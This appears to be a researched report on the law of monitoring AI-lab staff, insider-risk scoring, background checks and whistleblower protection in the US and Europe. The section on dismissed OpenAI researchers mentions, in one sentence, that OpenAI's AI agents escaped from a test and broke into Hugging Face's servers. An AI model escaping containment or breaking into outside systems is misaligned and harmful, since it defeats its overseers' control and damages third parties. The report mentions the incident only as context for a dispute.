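Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, explains that the law on stored messages protects an employee's personal account on another company's server, even if the employee left it open on a work computer.

In one case the firm describes, a fitness company's owner read a former employee's personal emails after the login details filled in automatically. A federal court found that this would have violated the Act and recommended excluding the emails from the lawsuit. In another, a real estate company fired an assistant who had used her personal account to write about a possible new job. She alleged that someone had opened the account through her work computer. The court let her claim proceed, and the parties settled.

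An employer that lets staff use a personal account for work may still break the law by reading it. An appeals court held that a South Carolina company may have done so when it read a former worker's Gmail after she left, even though it had approved her use of the account for her job, Legal Dive (2023) reported. New Jersey's supreme court has protected an employee's emails to her lawyer from a personal Yahoo account, even though she used her employer's computer, according to Fisher Phillips' *Cyber Privacy Wars* (2011).

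When Martin Hale, the fictional researcher, tries to upload training code to a personal account, the lab may block and record the attempt. It cannot legally log in to the account to look for other files. Recording his password along with his other keystrokes would not authorise anyone to use it. The lab would need his consent or help from a court.

Hale's phone is a harder case still, because he used it to photograph a whiteboard. California employers may not ask staff to reveal personal "social media", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 980* defines to include photographs, texts and email. The law makes an exception, reproduced by FindLaw, for material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation. The lab could ask Hale for the photograph if a colleague reported him, but it could not inspect everyone's phone each month.

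A lab can require staff who use their own phones for work to install software that controls a separate work area on the phone. California employers that require staff to use their own phones for work must reimburse a reasonable share of the phone bill. Issuing company phones to people who handle model weights is simpler.

### Repeated background checks

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a lab buys a background report from an outside agency, and alerts from a commercial record-monitoring service normally count as such reports. Before getting a report, the lab must tell the employee in a separate document that it may do so and get their written permission. Before it fires or demotes someone because of a report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights, so they can point out errors. If it then goes ahead, it must send them a second notice.

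Under the federal Act, a single, clearly worded permission can cover later checks. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires more detail, including the agency's name and the scope of the investigation. Many employment lawyers advise getting new permission for each check. An employee who sues individually can recover at least $10,000 for a violation of the California Act. If the lab searches court records itself, the federal Act doesn't apply, but California generally entitles the employee to copies of the records unless they have waived that right.

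Federal law makes an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct. A lab can hire outside investigators to examine a suspected theft without warning the employee or getting their permission. If it then punishes the employee, it must give them a summary of the findings, but it need not name its sources. The exception does not cover investigations of creditworthiness, so the lab could not use it to obtain Hale's credit report in secret.

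California also restricts how employers use criminal records. An employer may ask about an arrest while the employee is on bail or otherwise released before trial. If the case ends without a conviction, the employer generally may not seek or use the arrest record. Hale's drunk-driving arrest would produce an alert, but the lab might soon have to disregard it.

If he were convicted, the state's Fair Chance Act could apply. It requires an employer to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and to give the person at least five business days to respond before making a final decision. State regulations extend this process to existing employees whose records are reviewed because of a new company policy. Under San Francisco's ordinance, the test is whether a conviction has a direct and specific bearing on the job, and a drunk driving conviction is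 very weak evidence of whether someone can be trusted with training code.

Credit checks are easier to justify for researchers than for most workers. California bans them for most jobs but makes an exception for people with access to trade secrets, which would cover many research staff. The lab must tell the employee which exception it is using. Federal bankruptcy law bars a lab from firing someone solely because they went bankrupt.

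A California lab can lawfully learn about many of its staff's debts, but the real-time arrest alerts central to the government's vetting system would be of limited use to it.

### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test, and from punishing someone for refusing one. The ban covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs. In most cases, a private company would therefore break the law by following the Verkada executive's advice to use lie detectors where necessary.

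The polygraph exception most relevant to a lab covers investigations of a specific loss, including theft, industrial espionage and sabotage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must reasonably suspect that person. The employer must explain its grounds in writing at least 48 hours before the test, and it cannot act on the result without other evidence.

If someone leaked the weights and 40 people could have moved them, the lab could not give all 40 a polygraph test, because under federal regulations opportunity alone is generally not reasonable suspicion. California law also bars employers from demanding a test as a condition of keeping a job, and requires them to tell the employee so in writing. The federal government may test some contractor staff in defense and intelligence work, but that authority does not extend to the contractor.

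### Risk scores

Since January 2023, employees have had the same rights as customers under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers businesses as large as an AI lab. They can ask what data the company holds about them, correct errors and request deletion. California's attorney general has advised that a company's internal inferences about a person count as personal information, so Hale could ask for his risk score. The lab could refuse to delete data it needs for security, and might be able to withhold details that would reveal a trade secret.

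California has since added several rules on automated systems.

| Rule | Date | What it means for a risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil-rights regulations on automated decisions | In force since 1 October 2025 | The score must not discriminate unlawfully, for example by national origin |
| Privacy regulations on risk assessment | New systems since 1 January 2026; older ones by 31 December 2027 | The lab must weigh the privacy risks against the benefits in writing |
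| Privacy regulations on automated decisions | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Staff get notice, access and, in some cases, a right to opt out if software decides without meaningful human involvement |
| AB 1883 | 1 January 2027 | AI surveillance tools may not infer an employee's emotional state |
| SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | The lab may not discipline or fire someone on a score alone |

The duty to assess risks covers software, such as behavior analytics, that infers an employee's reliability, predispositions or behavior from systematic observation, even if a person makes every decision. The duties for automated decisions are easier to avoid because they don't apply if a reviewer understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to reject it.

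Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 and SB 947 on 30 September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that in October 2025 he vetoed an earlier bill on automated discipline because he thought its rules were too broad.

SB 947 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score or classification that helps someone make a decision about a person. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, shows that an employer relying primarily on such a score must have a human corroborate it, for instance with work records or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the score, the employer may not use it to discipline or fire anyone. If the employer does use the score to discipline or fire an employee, it must give them written notice, and they may ask for a description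 of the data used.

The law doesn't define "disciplinary decision", so temporarily suspending someone's access on full pay may or may not count as one. A cautious lab would have an analyst make that decision too. The law excludes firewalls and tools that manage identities and access, so it probably doesn't cover an automatic block on an unapproved transfer.

California's AB 1883 bans predicting workers' emotions, and the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) does not limit the ban to predictions from biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. An AI tool that rates the mood of employees' messages therefore appears to be unlawful from January, and MITRE had already advised against such tools. Employers may still use surveillance tools for other purposes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy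 and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would also have banned inferences about protected activity and inferences drawn from a person's gait.

Both laws exempt operations where a federal statute, regulation or contract for defense or national security work makes the tool reasonably necessary. A lab with one military contract could use the exemption for that work, but not for its commercial models.

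Two other bills matter less. AB 1331, which Newsom signed the same day, restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms (GovBuddy, *AB 1331*, 2026). AB 1221 would have let employees correct surveillance data used against them and required employers to revise a decision within 24 hours if the correction justified it (Proskauer, *Somebody's Watching Me*, 2025). It failed in February 2026 (BillSponsor, *California Assembly Bill 1221*).

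### Selection by nationality

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, religion, sex and national origin. A lab may not add points to a risk score because someone was born in China or has a Chinese name. Title VII makes an exception for jobs with a national security requirement under a federal statute or presidential order, but a lab's own security policy does not qualify.

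A neutral rule can also be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group and the employer can't show a business need for it. An alert for every trip to see family in Asia might fail this test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue, and California enforces its own law.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from preferring citizens over most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum in hiring or firing. People on temporary work visas lack this protection, although some courts let them sue under an older civil-rights statute. Title VII also protects them against discrimination by national origin. A lab can lawfully limit access to model weights to citizens if a federal law or government contract requires it for that job, but doing so without such a requirement is legally risky.

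Labs sometimes cite export controls as a reason to exclude foreign staff. Under these rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which may require a licence. The rules apply only to controlled technology, and they treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like citizens. A January 2025 regulation would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the regulation.

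A lab should identify the export-controlled item, work out who needs a licence and apply for one where possible. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents. A lab that cited export rules to reject every foreign applicant would take a much larger risk.

### Organising and life outside work

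The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The Act doesn't cover managers and supervisors. An employer may not spy on this activity or give staff the impression that it does. Nelson Mullins' *Electronic Workplace Monitoring* lists unfair-labor-practice and retaliation claims among the risks of monitoring.

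A petition like the one against keystroke recording at Meta would probably be protected. A lab could keep running its ordinary security logs while staff circulated one, but it should not search chat for the organisers' names. SB 947 will bar employers from using automated systems to predict who will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it. Whistleblower statutes also limit how a lab investigates complaints and leaks.

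California limits employers' control over employees' private lives. Employers may not direct or punish employees' political activity, so a lab could not lower a researcher's trust score for attending a protest against AI development. State law also protects most employees from punishment for using cannabis outside work. A broader provision protects lawful conduct away from work, but courts have read it as enforcing only rights that already exist elsewhere in law. It does not prevent a lab from forbidding current employees to do paid work for a competitor.

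### A monitoring plan in San Francisco

A hypothetical lab in San Francisco has 3,000 staff, 40 of whom can move model weights. It has no defense contracts. After a suspected theft, its security chief proposes a plan that would start in February 2027.

| Part of the plan | Position | Condition or reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log file access and block weight transfers to unapproved destinations | Lawful | Tell staff what the lab records and why |
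| Search work email and chat after an alert | Lawful | Use a signed policy, and have a lawyer handle messages to employees' own lawyers |
| Record and transcribe all confidential meetings | Conditional | Everyone present must consent |
| Open personal accounts through saved passwords | Barred | The lab needs the employee's consent or a court's help |
| Buy monthly criminal and credit reports on all staff | Conditional | Give notice and get permission; ignore arrests that led to no conviction; limit credit checks to staff in exempt jobs |
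| Score everyone's behavior each week and review the top ten | Conditional | Complete a risk assessment first and test for discrimination |
| Suspend anyone whose score passes a threshold, without human review | Conditional until July, then barred | Notice and opt-out rules already apply; SB 947 then requires more than a score |
| Use AI to detect anger in messages | Barred | AB 1883 |
| Add points for foreign birth or family abroad | Barred | Discrimination by national origin |
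| Give the 40 weight handlers a yearly polygraph | Barred | There is no specific loss or suspicion of each person |
| Require disclosure of paid outside work and approaches from foreign officials | Lawful | Ask everyone in the same job the same questions |

The barred parts are also among those with the least evidence, so the lab loses little by dropping them. It should also drop the monthly reports for most staff, which would avoid thousands of permissions and notices a year.

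Penalties vary greatly between the rules. If the lab ran its anger detector on all 3,000 staff and a court counted one violation per person, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 million. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) warns that the total could grow quickly if violations are counted per employee, per use or per incident. If a court counted one violation per person per working day, the maximum for a year of use would be $375 million.

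Under the revised plan, the lab could block Hale's upload, keep the record and ask him about it the same day. It could also ask why he had been reading another team's documents. If his answers were poor, it could remove his access while it investigated, without needing to know about his arrest or his debts.

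## What does European and British law allow?

European and British law let an AI lab log who copies model weights and investigate a suspected thief. The lab must tell staff about the monitoring, which settles most legal questions in the United States, but it must also be able to show that each form of monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

### Why a signature is not enough

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under both, an employer needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, including a log of the files a named engineer opened. Consent is a valid basis only if people give it freely and can withdraw it at any time. Employees who fear for their jobs can't easily refuse, so the EU's data-protection authorities advise employers not to rely on consent for most uses of staff data. Consent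 is also a poor basis for security monitoring, because an employee planning to steal data could withdraw it.

A lab would normally rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. It must identify a genuine interest, such as preventing the theft of weights, show that the monitoring is necessary, and weigh that interest against the effect on staff. Monitoring is not necessary if something less intrusive would work as well. An alert for weights sent to an unapproved destination would probably pass, because it reveals little about honest employees. Recording the keystrokes of 3,000 people probably would not, because the lab could protect the weights better by limiting who can copy them.

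If monitoring is likely to create a high risk for staff, the lab must first complete a data protection impact assessment. This covers what the monitoring involves, why the lab needs it, the risks to employees, and how the lab will reduce those risks. A behavior score for every employee would almost certainly require an assessment. A lab that expects its system to flag 660 honest people a year, as in the earlier example, should include that number and explain what will happen to those people.

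The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as a dismissal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lab would therefore risk breaching the GDPR if its analysts acted on risk scores without judging each case themselves.

### Messages in Romania and hidden cameras in Spain

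The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 countries, including Britain and Switzerland. If someone complains about monitoring by a private employer, the court examines whether the country's own courts protected that person's privacy.

A Romanian company asked one of its sales engineers, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account (Chatzinikolaou, 2017). The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with a transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It fired him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In September 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence (*Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

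The Grand Chamber also set criteria for judging such monitoring, which Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) discusses. National courts should ask:

- whether the employer gave advance notice of the monitoring and what it would involve
- how much it collected, for how long, and whether it read messages or only recorded that someone sent them
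- what reason it had, with a stronger one needed for reading messages
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- what safeguards applied, especially against reading messages without warning

The Romanian courts had not established whether Bărbulescu knew in advance that his employer might read his messages. A lab therefore can't rely on a policy that says only that its systems are for work.

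The second case began in a supermarket near Barcelona, where the manager found losses of about €82,000 over five months. In June 2009 he installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. Within ten days the hidden cameras had filmed cashiers cancelling purchases and letting customers and colleagues leave with the goods. The company dismissed 14 people. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the Spanish courts upheld five of the dismissals because the company had reasonable suspicions and had limited the filming to the tills and to a short period.

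A smaller panel of judges found in 2018 that Spain had violated the five employees' privacy, but the Grand Chamber disagreed the next year. According to CGLJ's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees’ Privacy*, the Grand Chamber accepted that the company had a "weighty justification" for filming in secret, and noted that the employees had not used the remedies available under Spanish data-protection law. It also said that a slight suspicion would not be enough to justify secret filming.

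If a log shows that Martin Hale, the fictional researcher, tried to upload training code, his lab could cite the supermarket case to justify secretly watching his account for a few days. The case would not justify secretly recording every researcher for a year on the chance that one of them was a thief.

### French fines for excessive monitoring

In December 2023 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. The company used data from each scan on workers' handheld scanners to measure their speed, quality and inactivity. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), three of these measures went beyond what the company's legitimate interests could justify. One flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, another flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes, and the third flagged interruptions of ten minutes or more. CNIL also objected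 to the company keeping all the data for 31 days.

France's highest administrative court cut Amazon's fine to €15 million in December 2025, PPC Land reported. It allowed all three indicators, partly because it interpreted them more narrowly than CNIL had. For example, it understood the indicator for short interruptions to cover only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. But it agreed with CNIL that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days.

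The appeal supports narrow rules over general surveillance. It doesn't mean a lab must delete security logs within a month, because a lab may need older logs to investigate a slow theft like Linwei Ding's at Google. CNIL's separate advice on security logs is generally to keep them for six months to a year, or longer if the organisation can justify it. A lab could keep records of weight transfers for longer than records of ordinary reading, and should write down the reason for each period.

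In a smaller case that is closer to office work, a real estate company used software that took regular screenshots of some employees' computers and detected when they stopped typing or moving the mouse. CNIL fined it €40,000, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The company had not done an impact assessment, and several people shared one login to the monitoring data, so nobody could tell who had looked at it. Amazon had made a similar mistake with its video system. An insider-risk program should therefore give each reviewer a separate account and log what that reviewer opens.

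The department store Samaritaine hid cameras in two stockrooms after a rise in thefts in 2023, a reason similar to the Spanish supermarket's. Employees found the cameras, which looked like smoke detectors, and took the memory cards, according to datenschutz notizen. CNIL fined the store €100,000. According to *Hidden cameras*, a summary by the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data-protection authorities, the store had not analysed the legal risks beforehand, recorded that the cameras were temporary, or told its data protection officer in time. The cameras also recorded private conversations. A lab that wants to watch a suspect secretly should settle these points in writing before it starts.

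CNIL, France's data protection authority, punished 16 organisations in 2025 for breaking the rules on filming employees, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026).

### German works councils

Employees at a German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. German law gives the council a say over technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so even a log of model weight transfers would normally be covered.

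The lab and the council would negotiate an agreement on what the software records, who can see it, how long the lab keeps it and what the lab may use it for. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides, so the council has no permanent veto. But the council can ask a court to stop an employer that starts monitoring before the terms are settled. The agreement cannot authorise monitoring that the GDPR forbids, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024.

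German courts also restrict how employers can use the results of monitoring. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let a company use keystroke records to justify firing a web developer, because the company had no concrete suspicion of serious misconduct when it installed the keylogger.

French staff committees have less power. An employer with at least 50 staff must consult its committee before introducing monitoring technology, but it can go ahead even if the committee objects. If the employer starts before the consultation is finished, a court can suspend the project until it is, as a court in Nanterre did in February 2025 with an employer's trial of AI tools.

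### Criminal records and social media

Employers in the EU may process data about criminal convictions only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. A Paris lab can ask an employee to show an extract from their criminal record if the job justifies it, but should not keep a copy. The extract an individual can obtain lists only the more serious convictions and penalties. A private lab has no access to a service that would report Hale's arrest in real time, as the FBI's would.

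In Britain, any employer can ask for a "basic" check, which shows conditional cautions and convictions that are not yet "spent" (old enough for the law to treat them as closed). More detailed checks are allowed only for listed jobs, such as work with children, and commercial AI research is not on the list. The service that lets employers recheck a certificate online does not cover basic checks, so a lab would need to get a new one each time. It is a criminal offence for a lab to make staff request their own police records and hand them over.

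Public social media posts are still personal data. In 2017 the EU's data-protection authorities advised employers not to screen the profiles of all their staff. Screening can reveal an employee's religion, health, union membership or political views, which the GDPR gives extra protection. A lab could more easily justify looking at one public account after someone reported that an employee had posted restricted code there.

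### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover software that judges mood from the words of a message. A lab in the EU would still have to justify using such software under the GDPR, which would be difficult given the lack of evidence that it identifies insider threats. California's new law appears to ban this software.

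The Act treats other workplace AI as "high-risk". Arthur Cox points out that this category includes systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. A lab would be unwise to rely on the argument that a security score does not evaluate performance. Software that only follows a narrow rule written by people is probably not an AI system, so the lab could use it without the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

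The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. An employer will then have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A lab that builds its own detector will also have a developer's duties, which include managing risks, testing accuracy and documenting how the system works. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, but a company protecting its commercial models would not qualify.

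### Monitoring and clearances in Britain

The main rules on a lab's monitoring of staff in London are Britain's version of the GDPR and the Human Rights Act, which requires British courts to take account of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The EU's AI Act does not generally apply to this monitoring.

The Information Commissioner's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers resembles EU regulators' advice. It says that consent is usually unsuitable, that employers should use the least intrusive method, and that people expect more privacy at home. Secret monitoring is for exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. Senior managers should authorise it, and it should be brief and involve as few people as possible. A lab may intercept messages on its own systems to detect unauthorised use if it has made reasonable efforts to tell users.

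The regulator has also acted against biometric scans, which OpenAI reportedly uses to control entry. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, because the company had not shown why it could not use cards instead. A lab has a better case for fingerprint scans at the door to a room that holds model weights, since an intruder could use someone else's card, but it would need to explain this in its impact assessment.

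British law has become more flexible than the EU's in two ways. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can skip the balancing test when it needs to use data to detect, investigate or prevent crime. The Act also allows fully automated decisions in more cases, as long as people can challenge them and ask for human review. An organisation must still show that its monitoring is necessary.

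A British lab can't get security clearances for its researchers without a sponsor, which must be a government body or a contractor whose government work requires cleared staff. National security vetting also usually requires several years' residence in Britain, which would delay many international recruits. Without a sponsor, a lab can still confirm identity, employment history and the right to work. The Equality Act covers discrimination by nationality, so a lab should not raise anyone's risk score for holding a foreign passport.

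### Switzerland's ban on monitoring behavior

Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own data-protection law. Its employment law lets employers use staff data only to judge someone's suitability for the job or to carry out the employment contract. An ordinance on health at work also bans systems whose purpose is to monitor employees' behavior. Systems that an employer needs for another purpose, such as security, are lawful if their design protects employees' health and freedom of movement.

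Swiss courts have allowed some monitoring under this rule. In 2009 the Federal Supreme Court accepted a camera in a jeweller's cash room, where staff spent little time. In 2013 it rejected evidence from spyware that a public employer in Ticino had secretly run on an employee's computer for about three months. The employer could have blocked unsuitable websites instead.

A rule that detects transfers of model weights fits Swiss law much better than a score that compares each researcher with their colleagues. The Swiss data-protection commissioner has long advised employers to examine internet and email logs without names first, and to identify a person only when there are signs of abuse. Individuals who deliberately breach certain duties under the data-protection law, such as the duty to inform people about data collection, face fines of up to 250,000 francs.

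### The same plan in four cities

Suppose the San Francisco lab from the previous section opens offices in London, Paris and Zurich and wants to use the same controls everywhere.

| Control | San Francisco | London | Paris | Zurich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log and block weight transfers | Lawful with notice | Lawful with notice and a written justification | As London, after consulting the staff committee | Lawful if the aim is to protect the weights |
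| Score everyone's behavior weekly | Risk assessment and human review | Impact assessment | Impact assessment and consultation; AI Act duties from December 2027 | May be a banned system |
| Read work messages after an alert | Signed policy | Advance notice and a limited search | As London, with extra protection for messages marked personal | Advance notice and signs of abuse |
| Record all screens and keystrokes | Possible with notice, but risky | Very hard to justify | Very hard to justify | Almost certainly barred |
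| Repeat criminal record checks | Permission and limits on use | Basic check, if the job justifies it | Employee shows an extract, if the job justifies it | Employee shows an extract, if the job justifies it |

The lab could use the weight-transfer rule in all four offices. It should leave the behavior score off in Zurich unless Swiss lawyers approve a version that hides names until there are concrete signs of theft. That version would also be easier to defend in London and Paris. Full screen recording is not worth keeping for one office, because it would require separate software and procedures and is risky even there.

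If a team in San Francisco reviews alerts about staff in Paris, the lab needs a legal basis for sending their personal data outside the EU, such as contract terms approved by the European Commission. Reviewers in Europe could handle the first stage of review and send a file naming the employee to San Francisco only when necessary.

If Hale worked in Paris, the lab could respond to his attempted upload just as in San Francisco. But if he had put the training code in a folder marked "personal" on his work laptop, the lab would normally have to invite him to be present when it opened the folder. French courts make an exception for a particular risk, and the attempted upload might qualify. The lab should copy the laptop's contents immediately, in case Hale deletes the folder while its lawyers decide whether the exception applies.

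## How can a lab investigate leaks without punishing whistleblowers?

A lab can investigate leaks without punishing whistleblowers if it decides which disclosures are legitimate before it looks for the source of a leak, and bars its investigators from looking into those disclosures. It has to decide in advance because its logs record that a file moved but not why, so a search for a spy can easily expose an employee who reported a danger to a regulator.

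### One file and three recipients

Suppose a lab's new model fails a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, and managers leave the result out of a public report. In the same week, three employees download the file of internal results, which all three have permission to open. Martin Hale, the fictional researcher, takes it to his investor. Owen Pike gives it to a journalist. Ellen Marsh, who runs the test, sends it to California's attorney general. If all three print the file at work and pass it on from home, the lab's records of them will look the same.

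Investigators looking for Hale would therefore find Pike and Marsh as well. Something similar happened in 2010 at the US Food and Drug Administration, where officials suspected a leak of confidential information about medical devices and secretly installed software that recorded the screens and keystrokes of five scientists. The software captured their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. In 2014 the health department's inspector general concluded that the officials had reasonable concerns about a leak, but should have asked lawyers beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate.

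### OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool

An AI model can make this kind of search much faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a report by The Information, a technology news site, citing one person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The model finds files or channels that contain the published information, lists who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

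It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught any leakers this way, or how this version differs from others. OpenAI engineers have presented an internal agent that answers questions using Slack messages and documents, and The Decoder suggests that it could be used for this purpose. It is also unclear from the account whether the tool can search messages to regulators or to employees' own lawyers, which matters most for whistleblowers.

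A list of people with access is weak evidence against any one of them, though it is a reasonable place to start. Suppose an article contains two secret details, one from a document that 300 people could open and one from a channel with 80 members, and 25 people had access to both. If the source is one of the 25, the other 24 are innocent. The source may also not be among the 25, because they could have heard one detail over lunch, or two people could each have supplied one.

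The same method would work on a letter from a regulator. If the attorney general's office asked the lab about the missing test result, someone could paste the question into the tool and get a short list of possible sources that included Marsh. A lab that builds such a tool should forbid that use.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

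Both sides gave further accounts in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had done. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

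Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain their actions at more length in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and IT staff failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

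OpenAI says its rules were clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Someone with access to the company's records could check much of the dispute, including Wang's explanation. A log of opened emails might make her look guilty, but the records of her request to IT and her message to the executive could clear her.

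*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing so. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. The criticism is fair if the fired researchers shared only what OpenAI had agreed to share. But a company can give evaluators wide access and still control who shares what with them, as long as it tells staff the rules.

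### What US law protects

Whether Marsh has legal protection depends on her job, what she reports and whom she tells. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees of companies that train the largest models, but only if their work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Marsh qualifies because she runs the weapons test, but an engineer who saw the same results while repairing a server probably would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

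Marsh must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk" or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A breach may be easier for her to show, because the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

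She can then report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or certain colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. If the lab fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

That rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, weeks after objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

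The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects Marsh from liability under trade-secret law if she gives the test results in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, as long as she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not excuse breaking into a system to get them, and it does not by itself stop the lab from firing her. The lab should mention this immunity in its contracts about confidential information. If it doesn't, it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from her in a federal trade-secret case.

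Securities law applies if the lab has misled investors, for example by exaggerating how well it protects its models. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the agency. An employee who reports to the SEC is protected from retaliation and may receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. At listed companies, which now include Anthropic, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor.

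The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people, but it is still only a bill. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. According to a Senate press release on Capitol Releases, it would protect current and former employees, and its remedies would include reinstatement and back pay.

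In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. But Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any version that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027.

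### What EU law protects

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Staff can also report directly to the authorities.

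The directive requires whoever receives a report to keep the reporter's identity confidential, along with anything that could reveal it, so a lab that searched its logs to find out who had used the channel would probably break the law. The directive also protects people who go public, but only if the authorities failed to act in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would be futile or risk retaliation. British law protects people who report dangers to health and safety even when no law has been broken, and it also sets strict conditions for going to the press.

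### Where the protection runs out

| Who receives the information | Employee in San Francisco | Employee in Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager or internal channel | Protected for suspected lawbreaking; SB 53 adds catastrophic risks, for some safety staff | Protected for breaches of the laws the directive covers |
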